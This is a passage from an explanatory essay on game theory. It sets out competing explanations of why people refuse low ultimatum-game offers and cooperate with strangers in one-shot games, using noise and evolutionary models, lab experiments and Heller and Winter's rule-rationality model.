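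If it isn't, people should drop the norm as they gain experience. Binmore claims that Nash equilibrium, with players who care only about money, predicts behaviour rather well under three conditions:

- the problem is fairly simple and the experimenter presents it clearly;
- the players have enough at stake;
- they have plenty of time to learn by trial and error.

The prisoner's dilemma is Binmore's best case. About half of beginners cooperate, but after ten rounds against a new opponent each time, more than 90% defect, according to van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014) in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*. In the ultimatum game, ten rounds change very little. Binmore cannot dismiss this result by saying that the experiments failed to meet his conditions, because Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) accept in *Learning To Be Imperfect* that the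 ultimatum game results have been replicated too often to be doubted.

His answer relies on the game having many Nash equilibria. Any division the norm prescribes is a Nash equilibrium outcome of the laboratory game, so players have little reason to move away from it as they gain experience. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so a cooperative norm is not stable.

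This explains why offers hardly move. But if every division is an equilibrium outcome, we can't predict which one will occur without independent knowledge of the norm. The theory also doesn't explain actual refusals, because in a Nash equilibrium of this kind the proposer offers enough and the responder accepts. In Güth's second week, almost a quarter of the pairs ended with nothing, so at least those pairs were not in such an equilibrium.

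### A taste for fair shares

The third explanation is that people simply dislike unfair divisions and will pay to avoid them. Such social preferences need no everyday game in the background. In a simple version, a responder who gets x while the proposer gets a larger amount y values the outcome at

x − k(y − x),

where k measures how much he minds being behind. Refusing gives both players zero, which he values at zero. If k = 1, he values 20 marks out of 100 at 20 − 60 = −40 and refuses, but he values 40 out of 100 at 40 − 20 = 20 and accepts. In general, he refuses any share below k/(1 + 2k) of the total, which is a third when k = 1. On this account he makes no mistake at all. He chooses the best act, and only an observer who looks at the money alone will think otherwise.

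The economist Larry Samuelson, who co-wrote the 1995 paper, sees merit in models of this type. In *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics* (2004), he points out that they make clear predictions and are easy to apply to new situations, which also makes it possible to show when they are wrong. Binmore reports that no preferences over the two players' money payoffs could fit the results of his two-stage ultimatum games. He also objects that people's behaviour in most games changes with experience, so a formula fitted to beginners won't predict what the same people do later.

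Gale and colleagues make the more basic complaint that a suitable idea of fairness can justify a very wide range of outcomes, while the origin of the idea remains unexplained. The first point applies equally to the rules that Aumann and Binmore infer from behaviour. The second is fair, but it isn't an objection to the claim that people have such tastes. Aumann's pride and a taste for punishing unfair offers could be the same feeling, with one account describing what it does now and the other explaining how people came to have it.

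### How refusals can survive learning

Binmore's account must also explain why responders keep refusing low offers. Each refusal loses them money, so trial and error should slowly teach them to accept. Proposers could then offer less, and the fair equilibrium would break down. Gale and colleagues built a model to find out when this happens.

In the model, a large population of proposers meets a large population of responders, and each pair divides 40 units. Each proposer always offers some number from 1 to 40, and each responder has a minimum that he will accept. The subgame-perfect outcome is an offer of 1. Players copy whatever earns more, according to a rule from evolutionary biology called the replicator equation. If x is the share of proposers who make a particular offer, π is what that offer earns on average, and m is the average earnings of all proposers, then x changes at the rate

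x(π − m).

Offers that earn more than average spread, and the others decline. The same equation governs the responders' minimums.

At the start, every offer and every minimum is equally common. An offer of i then has an i/40 chance of being accepted, so it earns the proposer (40 − i) × i/40 on average. The best offer is therefore an even split, i = 20. But responders who demand a lot lose the most and soon become rare, so somewhat lower offers begin to earn more. In the simulation, offers stop falling when nearly all proposers offer 9. Some responders would accept less, but enough would refuse that a lower offer would earn the proposer less on average. The responders who would refuse no longer lose by it, because they almost never receive such offers.

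Such a balance might be fragile, since a few low offers would be enough to make stubborn responders worse off than the rest. The researchers therefore added noise. In every period, a small fraction d of each population confuses the game with some other one and picks a strategy at random, so that x changes at the rate

(1 − d) × x(π − m) + d(1/40 − x).

The result depends mostly on which side is noisier, because noise among proposers and noise among responders have opposite effects. Confused proposers make low offers, and stubborn responders lose money by refusing them. Confusion among responders adds new stubborn ones, who replace those who have learned to accept. If one proposer in 1,000 offers 4 and the rest offer 9, a responder who refuses the 4 loses only 0.004 units per game on average, and even a little noise among responders can outweigh that small pressure to accept.

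| Noise | Final offer, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Responders ten times as noisy as proposers | 9 |
| Both equally noisy | 7 |
| Proposers ten times as noisy as responders | 2 or 3 |
| Proposers a hundred times as noisy as responders | 1 |

In a simplified version of the game, the proposer makes either a high offer, which gives both players 2, or a low one. If the responder accepts the low offer, the proposer gets 3 and the responder gets 1. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. When a share y of responders would accept, a low offer earns the proposer 3y on average, so the high offer is better as long as y is below two-thirds. Confused responders accept and refuse equally often, which pulls y towards one-half. Confused proposers make some low offers, and because responders earn more by accepting these than by refusing, this pulls y towards 1.

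When nearly all proposers make the high offer and noise is slight, the two pulls balance if

(responders' noise)/(proposers' noise) = y(1 − y)/[(2 − 3y)(2y − 1)].

For y between one-half and two-thirds, the right-hand side is at least 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. If responders are less than 5.8 times as noisy as proposers, no balance exists and low offers take over. If they are ten times as noisy, play can settle where about 53% of responders would accept a low offer. Because this is below two-thirds, proposers keep making high offers. If an accepted low offer earned the proposer 5 instead of 3, high offers would earn more only while y was below two-fifths. Noise that pulls y towards one-half could not keep it below two-fifths, so play would always end at the subgame-perfect outcome.

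Gale and colleagues argue that responders should be noisier than proposers because people pay less attention when less is at stake. Near the subgame-perfect outcome, a responder can lose only 1 unit, while a proposer can lose almost the whole sum. When the researchers made noise depend on the stakes, responders ended up 2 to 3.5 times as noisy as proposers. The final offer was 9 in all 16 versions they ran.

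The researchers stress that the 22% figure means little, because a different pattern of noise would change it. Real proposers usually offer about 40%. The researchers argue that the pure ultimatum game gives the proposer all the power, whereas people learned their norms in everyday bargaining, where responders can look for a better deal or build a reputation for toughness. Those norms should therefore be more generous to responders.

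Learning would also take far too long to show up in an experiment. *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way* (Binmore and Swierzbinski, 2006) describes a simulation in which proposers begin by offering about 33 of the 40 units and end by offering 10. Hardly anything changes for about the first 5,000 periods, while a typical experiment lasts ten rounds.

The weak point is the claim that refusing costs almost nothing. This is true in the simulation, where low offers have nearly disappeared, but in the laboratory people do get low offers and turn them down. Samuelson acknowledges that refusing often means giving up a significant amount, and that players in the ultimatum game lose more by departing from the theory than players in many other experiments. He also asks what a responder could have to learn, since the choice between 2 marks and nothing doesn't become clearer with practice.

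Van Schoor's (2025) Stellenbosch University dissertation, *Evolutionary Models of the Ultimatum Game*, casts more doubt on the model. Van Schoor worked out how individuals would have to learn for the two populations to behave as the 1995 equations require. To get fairly equal divisions, individual proposers and responders have to learn at unreasonably different rates. The result also does not hold in finite populations, where chance affects which strategies spread.

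Van Schoor gets better results by letting responders build reputations. This is more complicated than in the example of the woman who refuses anything below 40, because a responder can become known for refusing low offers only if she receives some. If everyone makes her good offers from the start, they never learn whether she would refuse a low one. In the dissertation's models, what people know about one another therefore depends on how they play. Some reputations harm a responder and some help her, and together they can produce both fairly equal offers and refusals of low ones.

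These models can also explain how a fairness norm arises in a society that doesn't have one. The 1995 model can't do this. When its responders begin by accepting any offer of 3 units or more, for example, proposers end up offering 3. Reputation, which is central to Aumann's account, thus seems to explain something that noise alone can't. The models show that reputation could have produced the norm, but they aren't evidence that it did.

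### Evidence that separates the explanations

Much of the evidence about proposers doesn't help to choose between the explanations, because proposers mainly seem to be trying to avoid refusals. In dictator games, where the other person cannot refuse, people give less, though most still give something. Zamir also describes an experiment in which the responder might not know how much the points were worth to the proposer. Proposers offered less when they thought the responder would still accept, and were content to look fair.

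In another experiment, Zamir and his colleague Eyal Winter mixed computer players with real ones for 50 or 70 rounds. With 20 real players and no computers, offers in the last ten rounds averaged 42 out of 100. When another 20 real players were joined by computers that made and accepted offers of about 15, the real players' average offer fell from 40 in the first ten rounds to 29 in the last ten, and the most common offer fell from 50 to 20. In a group that played with very fair computers, the average ended at 49. Proposers learn what responders will accept rather than holding to one idea of a fair offer, so it is the responders' refusals that need explaining.

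Larger sums should help distinguish between two explanations for rejecting low offers. If people reject them because working out exceptions isn't worth the effort, they should start making exceptions when a lot of money is at stake. If they dislike unequal shares in the way the formula describes, they should reject offers of the same percentage however large the sum. Zamir mentions experiments with $100 and, in Indonesia, with 200,000 rupiahs, which was about three months' income. He considers the usual pattern robust to the size of the stakes. Binmore and Swierzbinski likewise think that even splits remain the most common offer when the sum is large.

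Generous offers are weak evidence of how responders would treat low ones. A proposer with three months' income at risk has good reason to play safe, and if hardly anyone makes a low offer, responders have few chances to refuse one. To learn how responders treat low offers when the sums are large, an experimenter has to get proposers to make such offers.

Games that treat the second player just as badly are more informative. Van Damme and colleagues recall that the 1982 paper contained a second game, which few people read about. One player divides five black chips and nine white chips into two piles, and the other chooses a pile. Every chip is worth 2 to the first player, while black chips are worth 2 and white chips 1 to the second. A selfish first player separates the colours. The second player then earns the most by taking the black chips, which gives him 10 and the first player 18. If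 he takes the white chips instead, he gets 9 and the first player gets only 10.

Someone who minds being behind should be eager to do this, since giving up 1 unit reduces the other player's payoff by 8. With k = 1 in the formula above, he values the black pile at 10 − 8 = 2 and the white pile at 9 − 1 = 8. Anyone with k above 1/7 should take the white chips. Refusing a fifth of the money in the ultimatum game requires a k above 1/3, so everyone who refuses a fifth should also take the white chips. Yet the selfish prediction was much more accurate in this game than in the ultimatum game.

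Van Damme and colleagues suggest that the unfairness is less obvious when people have to calculate it, and that people are used to dividing and choosing in real life. Both suggestions fit a rule that responds to familiar signs of an insult better than they fit a precise preference for equal payoffs.

Aumann's rule does not easily explain behaviour in the "best shot" game, in which two players in turn decide how much to contribute to something that benefits both, and only the larger contribution counts. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the first player leaves the second to contribute and earns 3.7, while the second earns 0.4. If people follow a rule against letting others kick them in the stomach, it should apply here, but van Damme and colleagues report that players move towards this outcome fairly quickly.

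Binmore's account explains this well. According to Gale and colleagues, the only other equilibrium without random choices reverses the two payoffs, so there is no equal division for a fairness norm to settle on. Güth suggested the reply that no equal outcome in this game is efficient, which would also help Aumann. A second player who gets 0.4 may feel less insulted if the first player had no good way to share equally.

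Van Damme and colleagues note that responders are also more likely to accept 1 out of 10 when the proposer is not to blame, either because chance made the division or because the rules forced the proposer to be unfair. This counts against any theory in which people care only about who ends up with how much, because the payoffs are the same in each case. Aumann can explain it easily, since nobody earns a reputation as a sucker by accepting the result of a lottery.

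In interviews, the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon attributed both their role in the game and the offer they received to luck. They accepted almost any offer, though their proposers offered only 26% on average and most often 15%. At the other extreme, the Lamalera of Indonesia offered 57% on average. If evolution gave everyone the same sense of pride, people must learn when to feel insulted in some other way. Aumann allows for this when he says that rules form by learning, evolution or copying, but his account needs Binmore's local norms to explain why an offer that insults an American student doesn't bother a Machiguenga villager.

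## Cooperating with strangers in one-shot games

People help strangers who can do nothing for them in return. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of travellers who tip in foreign restaurants they will never visit again. In the laboratory, many beginners cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

Rule rationality explains cooperation with strangers in one-shot games much as it explains refusals in the ultimatum game. We will see most of the people we deal with again, so starting out friendly is a good rule, and people follow it even with a partner they will never see again. The rule could have evolved among our ancestors, or each person could learn it from daily life. Evidence for one of these explanations is not evidence for the other.

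### How likely a second meeting has to be

Suppose that a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 3. Ann plays with a stranger, either for a single round or in a repeated game with a 90% chance of another round after each one. The stranger plays tit for tat, which means he cooperates in the first round and then copies Ann's previous move.

If they meet only once, Ann gets 3 − 1 = 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. A repeated relationship lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 rounds on average, so she can expect 10 × 2 = 20 if she keeps cooperating. If she always defects, she gets 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, because the stranger stops cooperating.

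| | One-shot meeting | Repeated tie |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 2 | 20 |
| **Ann defects** | 3 | 3 |

Ann can't tell which kind of meeting it is. If p is the chance of a repeated tie, cooperating brings her

20p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 18p

on average, while defecting brings her 3. Cooperating is better when 2 + 18p is greater than 3, so when p is greater than 1/18, or about 5.6%.

Delton and Krasnow (2014) give the example of a traveller who refuses to share a cab with a man at the airport because he assumes they will never meet again. The man turns out to chair a department, and the traveller loses a job. Sharing a cab with someone he would never meet again would also be a mistake, but it would do him little harm.

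The stranger may not be a reciprocator, however. Suppose he plays tit for tat with probability s and otherwise always defects, and that Ann stops cooperating with anyone who defects. Being friendly in the first round costs her 1 whoever he is. It brings her 18 later, but only if the tie is repeated and the stranger reciprocates. She should therefore cooperate if p × s is greater than 1/18. If cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, and the tie continues with probability w, the condition is

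p × s × (b − c) × w/(1 − w) > c.

So far, following the best rule is also the best act. If Ann thinks there is a 10% chance of a repeated tie with a reciprocator, cooperating is the best act, even if they never meet again. Likewise, insuring a house is not a mistake just because the house doesn't burn down. Rule rationality is needed to explain cooperation only when the chance of a repeated tie is too small to justify it.

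### Evolving to give strangers the benefit of the doubt

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, simulated how natural selection would handle uncertainty about whether two strangers will meet again. In every generation, 500 agents formed pairs, some of which met once and some repeatedly. Before choosing, each agent saw a number that tended to be higher in repeated pairs, representing clues such as the stranger's accent or the distance from home. An agent that chose to cooperate played tit for tat, and one that chose to defect did so in every round. Agents with higher payoffs had more offspring, and each simulation ran for 10,000 generations.

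In one set of simulations, agents combined a clue about whether they would meet again with the true proportion of one-shot pairs and drew the more likely conclusion. The rate at which they cooperated after concluding that a meeting was one-shot started near zero and could evolve. When half of the pairs met only once and the benefit of cooperation was three times its cost, 16% of these conclusions were wrong. By the end, agents who had concluded that a meeting was one-shot cooperated 87% of the time if repeated ties averaged 5 rounds, and 96% if they averaged 10. With clearer clues, only 7% of these conclusions were wrong, and agents who had reached them cooperated 47% of the time when ties averaged 10 rounds.

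The formula above fits these results quite well. If all partners reciprocate, cooperating is advantageous when the chance of a repeated tie is above 12.5% for ties of 5 rounds and above 5.6% for ties of 10. A 16% chance exceeds both thresholds. A 7% chance only just exceeds the threshold for ties of 10 rounds, so selection for cooperating was weak.

In the other set of simulations, agents always acted on their conclusions, but they evolved to need a great deal of evidence before concluding that a meeting was one-shot. When the benefits were similarly modest, they cooperated in about 60% of one-shot meetings and defected in only 1% of repeated ones.

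Delton and colleagues varied how much cooperating paid off, how long ties lasted, how clear the clues were and what share of pairs were one-shot. One-shot cooperation mostly failed to evolve only where ties were so short and benefits so small that cooperation would not have evolved in repeated pairs either. They also tried a version in which agents accidentally defected one time in 20 and their partners never forgave them. This reduced cooperation substantially only when 90% of pairs met just once. They think that even a 10% share of one-shot pairs is probably ten times too high for our hunter-gatherer ancestors.

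### What the simulated agents could not do

An agent that sees a 16% chance of a repeated tie is right to cooperate, even if it labels the meeting one-shot, though Delton and colleagues describe their agents as cooperating "irrationally". Suppose Ann, in the setting with ties of 10 rounds, worked out the exact odds of a repeated tie from each clue and cooperated whenever they were better than 1 in 18. She would cooperate in 66% of one-shot meetings and defect in just under 1% of repeated ones. The simulated agents evolved a simple rule that produces nearly the same behaviour as choosing the best act each time, as Ann does.

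Error management is the idea that people are biased towards the less harmful of two possible mistakes. In *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, Zimmermann and Efferson (2017) object that the general form of this model is "exceedingly flexible". The same objection applies to rule rationality when nobody has measured the environment.

It is easy to see from the worked example how such a result could be fragile. Suppose Ann defects at first but cooperates from then on if she meets the stranger again, since a second meeting shows her that the tie is a repeated one. She gets 3 in the first round. In the second, the stranger copies her defection while she cooperates, so she loses 1. After that, both cooperate. Her expected total from a repeated tie is

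3 − 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 20 = 18.3.

Cooperating from the beginning would have brought her 20, so defecting first loses her only 1.7 instead of 17. Cooperating at once is now better only if 2 + 18p is greater than 3 + 15.3p, which requires p to be above 37%. If the stranger is more forgiving and overlooks a single defection, defecting first brings her 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, so she should always begin by defecting.

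| How the stranger responds to a first defection | Chance of a repeated tie above which Ann should cooperate at once |
|---|---|
| Never cooperates again | 5.6% |
| Copies it, then forgives | 37% |
| Overlooks it | None is high enough |

Delton and colleagues' agents had to keep defecting if they defected in the first round. The conclusion that people should be kind to almost every stranger therefore depends on bad first impressions being very hard to repair. This is sometimes true, as the traveller can't go back and share the cab. But where an apology is enough, it makes sense to wait and see whether one meets the person again before being kind.

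In *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation*, Zefferman recreates the original model with help from Delton and Krasnow, but rejects their conclusion and argues that the model instead shows the benefits of a psychology built around norms.

### Players who know that they won't meet again

The economist Ernst Fehr and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich have challenged the idea that one-shot cooperation results from a misfiring rule. Delton and colleagues cite Fehr and Henrich for the finding that most subjects say they believe the experimenter when told a game is one-shot. If they do believe this, they haven't mistaken the game for the start of a relationship, and their cooperation needs another explanation, such as social preferences.

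Delton and colleagues reply that people's stated beliefs may not be what guides their behaviour. Someone can sincerely say that he won't meet his partner again, and be more or less sure of it, but may have no access to the mental process that makes him cooperate. They also point out that telling people they are anonymous often fails to make them more selfish, while a procedure that visibly guarantees anonymity does make them less generous.

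The reply defends the theory but also changes it. Partners who meet again in the simulations recognise each other, but in an anonymous experiment they would not, so a partner could not reward or punish Ann even if they did meet again. The chance of a later reward or punishment is therefore close to zero, far below 1 in 18. If Ann's rule depended on the true odds, she would defect. To explain why she cooperates, one has to assume that her rule depends on older clues, such as being among fellow students, and very little on what an experimenter says.

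The claim that people follow a coarse rule is coherent, and it implies a gap between rule and act. The evidence on visible anonymity gives it some support, since generosity falls when the cues our ancestors relied on get weaker. However, people may also be generous because they care what the experimenter will think of them. Hiding their choices from the experimenter as well would then remove a good reason to be generous, so a fall in generosity would not be evidence about our ancestors.

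### Repeated dealings may not be enough

Even in long relationships, evolution may not favour cooperation as reliably as the theory assumes. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) simulated partners who choose how much to give. Most earlier models allowed partners only to cooperate or defect. In each game, both players receive 1 unit and can transfer any part of it to the other, who gets double. A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's latest transfer.

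An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose everyone opens by transferring the full unit and responds to a transfer of x with 0.2 + 0.8x. Everyone then keeps transferring the full unit and earns 2 per game. Now suppose some people adopt a more lenient response, 0.8 + 0.2x. As long as everyone transfers the full unit, the two responses produce the same behaviour, so the lenient one can spread by chance.

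The difference matters when a newcomer arrives who responds to a transfer of x with 0.3 + 0.4x. He gives more than a stingy partner and less than a generous one, a pattern Efferson and colleagues call ambiguous reciprocity. After a few rounds, transfers between newcomer and resident settle, and the newcomer's earnings depend on how lenient the residents are.

| Newcomer's response | Residents' response | Newcomer earns per game | Residents earn with each other |
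|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 0.4x | 0.2 + 0.8x (strict) | 1.74 | 2.00 |
| 0.3 + 0.4x | 0.8 + 0.2x (lenient) | 2.20 | 2.00 |
| 0.5x | 0.3 + 0.4x (ambiguous) | 1.56 | 1.50 |

The newcomer does worse with strict residents than they do with each other, so they keep him out. He does better among lenient residents, so his strategy spreads. Once it is common, someone who gives back only half of what his partner gave can do even better, and cooperation breaks down.

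In the simulations too, cooperation often arose when ambiguous strategies were possible, but it never lasted. Almost nothing changed when each pair played 1,000 games instead of 100, or when agents could make mistakes. Efferson and colleagues conclude that a history of repeated dealings can't explain cooperation in one-shot games, because it can't explain cooperation even in repeated ones.

Competition between groups did little better on its own. In principle, groups of cooperators should earn more and replace groups of selfish people, but migration and selection within groups soon made the groups alike. Cooperation survived only under a delicate combination of conditions. When the researchers combined repeated dealings with competition between groups, cooperation within groups lasted under a wide range of conditions. Competition between groups helped keep populations at cooperative equilibria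 among the many that the folk theorem allows.

In the combined simulations, agents evolved to open generously with members of their own group and respond to each transfer by giving more, but to offer outsiders little at first and give back less than they had received.

Efferson and colleagues tested this prediction with people from two horticultural groups in Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka. The groups lived about 30 km apart and remembered no hostilities between them. Each player received 5 kina, about half a high daily wage for a local labourer. The first player could transfer some of it, the second could transfer money back, and the experimenter doubled both transfers. Each pair played once and anonymously, but both players knew which group the other came from. First players gave much more to members of their own group. Second players tended to answer low transfers from insiders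 with larger ones and to return less than outsiders had given them, as the combined model predicted.

This result doesn't rule out a rule-rational explanation, but the explanation would need a different selection environment, in which people dealt with one another repeatedly while their groups also competed. It is less clear that the villagers were following an evolved rule at all, because people who grow up dealing mainly with their own group could learn from experience that insiders return favours, and would then play much the same way.

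In a laboratory experiment described in *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, competition between groups greatly increased cooperation within them, even though the experimenters re-formed the groups every round. But competition also made cooperating more profitable for the individual, so the players may simply have responded to incentives.

### Habits from twenty minutes of play

The claim that people learn the rule is easier to test, because an experimenter can create the conditions that favour one rule over another. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) had 96 people play a series of prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners and then a set of one-shot games. In some sessions, each prisoner's dilemma had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted 8 rounds on average. In the others, the chance was 1/8, and most games ended after one round.

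In both versions, two cooperators got 4 each and two defectors got 1 each. Someone who defected against a cooperator got 5 in the long games and 6 in the short ones. If his partner never cooperated again, a player who defected in a long game could gain 1 but lose 3 in each of the 7 further rounds he could expect. In a short game, he could gain 2 and expect to lose only about 0.4, because the expected number of further rounds was 1/7. The players responded to these incentives, cooperating about 71% of the time in the long games and 15% in the short ones.

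Everyone then made the same one-shot decisions. In the dictator game, players chose how much of their money to give to someone who had none. In the public goods game, four players could pay into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.6 and divided it equally among the four, so each unit paid in returned only 0.4 to its contributor. In the trust game, one player could hand over his money, which the experimenters tripled, and the other decided how much to return. The players also took both roles in an ultimatum game.

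| Decision | After short games | After long games |
|---|---|---|
| Share given away as dictator | 9.5% | 22.7% |
| Share paid into the common fund | 26.2% | 39.5% |
| Players who handed over their money in the trust game | 46.2% | 54.6% |
| Share returned in the trust game | 22.1% | 33.7% |
| Share offered in the ultimatum game | 35.0% | 38.3% |
| Smallest share accepted in the ultimatum game | 25.6% | 21.5% |

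Players who came from the long games gave an average of 37.8% across the five decisions to give, and those from the short games gave 27.8%. The two groups did not differ statistically significantly in the money they handed over in the trust game or in the smallest share they would accept.

The dictator game matters most here because the giver has nothing to gain. But dictators may have assumed their recipients were as nice or as nasty as their earlier partners, so Peysakhovich and Rand ran a further experiment with 237 American online workers, who knew the recipient had not taken part in the earlier games. Those who had played against tit for tat gave away about 27% of their money, compared with about 17% for those who had played against constant defectors.

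The habits also affected how people judged others. In a second laboratory experiment, with 122 people, players could spend up to 20 units to punish someone who had been selfish towards a third person. They spent about 9 units punishing the most selfish behaviour after long games and about 7 after short games.

This is the most direct evidence for rule rationality among the studies of one-shot cooperation. The experimenters chose the environment at random, people adopted the behaviour that paid there, and they carried it over into games where it did not pay. The same evidence is less helpful to Aumann's account of the ultimatum game. If lasting relationships teach people not to accept low offers, the long games might have made them harder to please, but they were ready to accept slightly less, if anything. (The long games contained no low offers to refuse, so they offered little practice in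 pride.)

The evidence is limited because the experimenters assigned whole sessions to one version or the other, and the first experiment had only six sessions. It also had no group that went straight to the one-shot games, so we can't tell whether the long games made people more generous or the short games made them less so. Peysakhovich and Rand predict that people in countries with strong institutions, such as the United States, would behave like players from the long games even without practice. If they are right, the short games partly undid a habit that the players had brought with them.

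Other experiments have had mixed results. Peysakhovich and Rand mention one in which earlier repeated play did not affect behaviour in one-shot trust games, and another in which experience of competitive markets made people care less about fairness in the ultimatum game for some time afterwards. How far a habit spreads seems to depend on how people acquired it.

### Do quick answers reveal the rule?

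If one-shot cooperation is a habit, people who stop to think should be able to override it. According to Rand and colleagues' social heuristics hypothesis, people turn behaviour that usually benefits them in daily life into an automatic response, and deliberation then helps them see when selfishness would benefit them more.

Peysakhovich and Rand tested this with three puzzles that have tempting wrong answers. In one, Mark and Adam's ages add up to 28, and Mark is 20 years older than Adam. Many people say that Adam is 8, but he is 4. Among the 65 players who got at least one puzzle wrong, the long games increased giving by 16 percentage points. Among the 31 who got all three right, the long games reduced giving by 3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

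The researchers' regression results imply the following averages for the five decisions to give.

| | After short games | After long games |
|---|---|---|
| At least one wrong answer | 25% | 41% |
| All answers right | 36% | 33% |

The reflective players were less affected by the games they had just played, as the hypothesis predicts. But they still gave about a third of their money in either case, and after the short games they gave more than the intuitive players did. Some of this may have been self-interest, since a good offer in the ultimatum game avoids a refusal. Even so, careful thought doesn't seem to have convinced them to keep everything. Their behaviour fits a settled preference for sharing, or a much older habit that three puzzles can't detect, better than it fits a rule that people drop as soon as they think about it.

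The broader claim that intuition favours cooperation comes from *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, which Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak published in 2012. Nautilus' *Selfishness Is Learned* explains that people who responded quickly gave more than those who took their time or were encouraged to think. Rand later found the same pattern in a meta-analysis of 51 studies. But Peysakhovich and Rand acknowledge that several experiments by other researchers found no effect.

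The speed of people's answers is weak evidence. Generous people may answer faster because they find the choice easy, in which case hurrying a selfish person would not make him generous. To avoid this problem, experimenters have to assign time limits at random, but the null results come from experiments that manipulated how people thought. Even if hurried people do cooperate more, this shows only that the response is automatic. People could have learned it in repeated dealings, it could have evolved, or they could like to share. A better test would compare societies. If the habit comes from daily life, people who live where cooperation rarely benefits them should be selfish whether they hurry or not.

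### How long the habit lasts

A learned rule should fade when following it no longer benefits people, as with cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Peysakhovich and Rand describe two experiments in which people first played repeated games where cooperation was an equilibrium, then games where it was not. Cooperation was slightly higher just after the switch than later, but soon fell to a very low level.

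A habit would explain the initial excess of cooperation, and the quick decline supports Fehr and Henrich's view that people can tell one-shot from repeated dealings. The decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that evolution has fixed a rule of cooperating with strangers. It fits better with a learned rule, because people leave the laboratory and return to colleagues and neighbours with whom cooperation is beneficial, which restores the habit. Similarly, a traveller who tips abroad has had plenty of practice at home. Peysakhovich and Rand add that even a short-lived habit can have lasting effects in games with several equilibria, because it may determine which one people reach.

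But a decline in contributions doesn't by itself prove that players had a habit of cooperating. In a public goods game, people who contribute only if others do may stop when they see others contributing less. Other players may have misunderstood the rules at first, and contribute less as they realize that each unit they put in returns only 0.4 to them. Having people play with computers would help to identify those who contribute for the sake of others, since nobody benefits from a gift to a computer. It would not separate confusion from habit, because people in the habit of cooperating could also contribute when playing with a computer.

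Confusion can't explain all of the giving, though. In Peysakhovich and Rand's online experiment, three-quarters of the players correctly answered a question about the payoffs in the dictator game. Those among them who had just played four opponents who always defected still gave about 17% of their money to a stranger who had not helped them and could not reciprocate. A habit from outside the laboratory may have persisted through those four games, but a taste for sharing would explain the giving at least as well.

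## Treating different games alike when others can see it

A shop that refuses every late return will sometimes lose a customer it wanted to keep. But customers who know about the policy don't waste the staff's time with excuses. Like the family that never pays ransoms, the shop benefits because other people know its rule and respond to it. Such a rule can work better than deciding case by case, even for someone who finds thinking effortless.

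In *Rule Rationality* (2016), the economists Yuval Heller and Eyal Winter formally model people who treat different games alike and let others see that they do. Many of their examples are moral or religious. An observant Jew won't work on the Sabbath, whatever the consequences, and a man selling a used car may refuse on principle to bargain, however eager he is to sell.

### How the model works

Ann and Ben know which games they might play and how likely each one is. They then go through three steps:

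1. Each of them sorts the games into groups.
2. They see how the other has sorted them.
3. Chance draws a game, and each of them acts.

A player must act the same way in every game within a group. Ann may know that two games differ, but if she has grouped them, she can't act on the difference. In the earlier notation, she chooses her own set R of feasible rules and lets Ben see it.

A rule-rational equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of this procedure. Neither player can gain by grouping the games differently, given how both would then play, or by acting differently once they have seen each other's groups. The equilibrium is act-rational if both players keep every game separate, in which case they play a Nash equilibrium in each. It is non-act-rational if their behaviour in at least one game is not a Nash equilibrium of that game.

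Heller and Winter think of groupings and behaviour as spreading through a population by cultural learning, with more successful types becoming more common, rather than as things people work out for themselves.

### Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma

In their first example, chance picks one of two games at even odds. One is a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
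|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 9, 9 | 0, 9.5 |
| **Ann defects** | 9.5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The other is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best if the other player cooperates too.

| Stag hunt | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 9, 9 | 0, 8.5 |
| **Ann defects** | 8.5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ann and Ben keep the games separate, they both defect in the prisoner's dilemma and get 1 each. In the stag hunt they get at most 9 each, so they average at most (1 + 9)/2 = 5. If they group the games and cooperate in both, they always get 9 each.

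Because Ann has grouped the games, she can defect only by defecting in both, which would earn her 9.5 in one and 8.5 in the other if the other player cooperates. At even odds, that averages 9, the same as cooperating. If the stag hunt is slightly more likely, cooperating is strictly better. For example, if the stag hunt comes up 60% of the time, defecting against a cooperator earns an average of only 0.4 × 9.5 + 0.6 × 8.5 = 8.9.

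Ann might instead separate the games and defect only in the prisoner's dilemma. If Ben kept cooperating, she would get 0.4 × 9.5 + 0.6 × 9 = 9.2. But Ben sees that she has separated the games and knows that she will defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Even if he expects her to cooperate in every stag hunt, he gets 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 by cooperating in both games and 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 8.5 = 5.5 by defecting in both. He therefore defects, Ann's best reply is to defect too, and she ends up with 1 instead of 9.

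Ben's response is less certain when stag hunts make up more than two-thirds of the games. He then does better to keep cooperating as long as he expects Ann to cooperate in the stag hunt, so Ann could defect in the prisoner's dilemma without losing his cooperation. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium after she separates the games, however, and the model doesn't determine which equilibrium they would reach.

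Ann and Ben cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma only because the same rule covers the stag hunt. Heller and Winter prove a more general result. Suppose one game has a good equilibrium and a worse one, and any player who unilaterally departs from either is strictly worse off. If that game is common enough, there is an equilibrium in which players treat every rarer game as if it were the common one.

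### Trading without looking too closely

The second example is about trade, which takes place only if both players agree to it. Each of three situations is equally likely.

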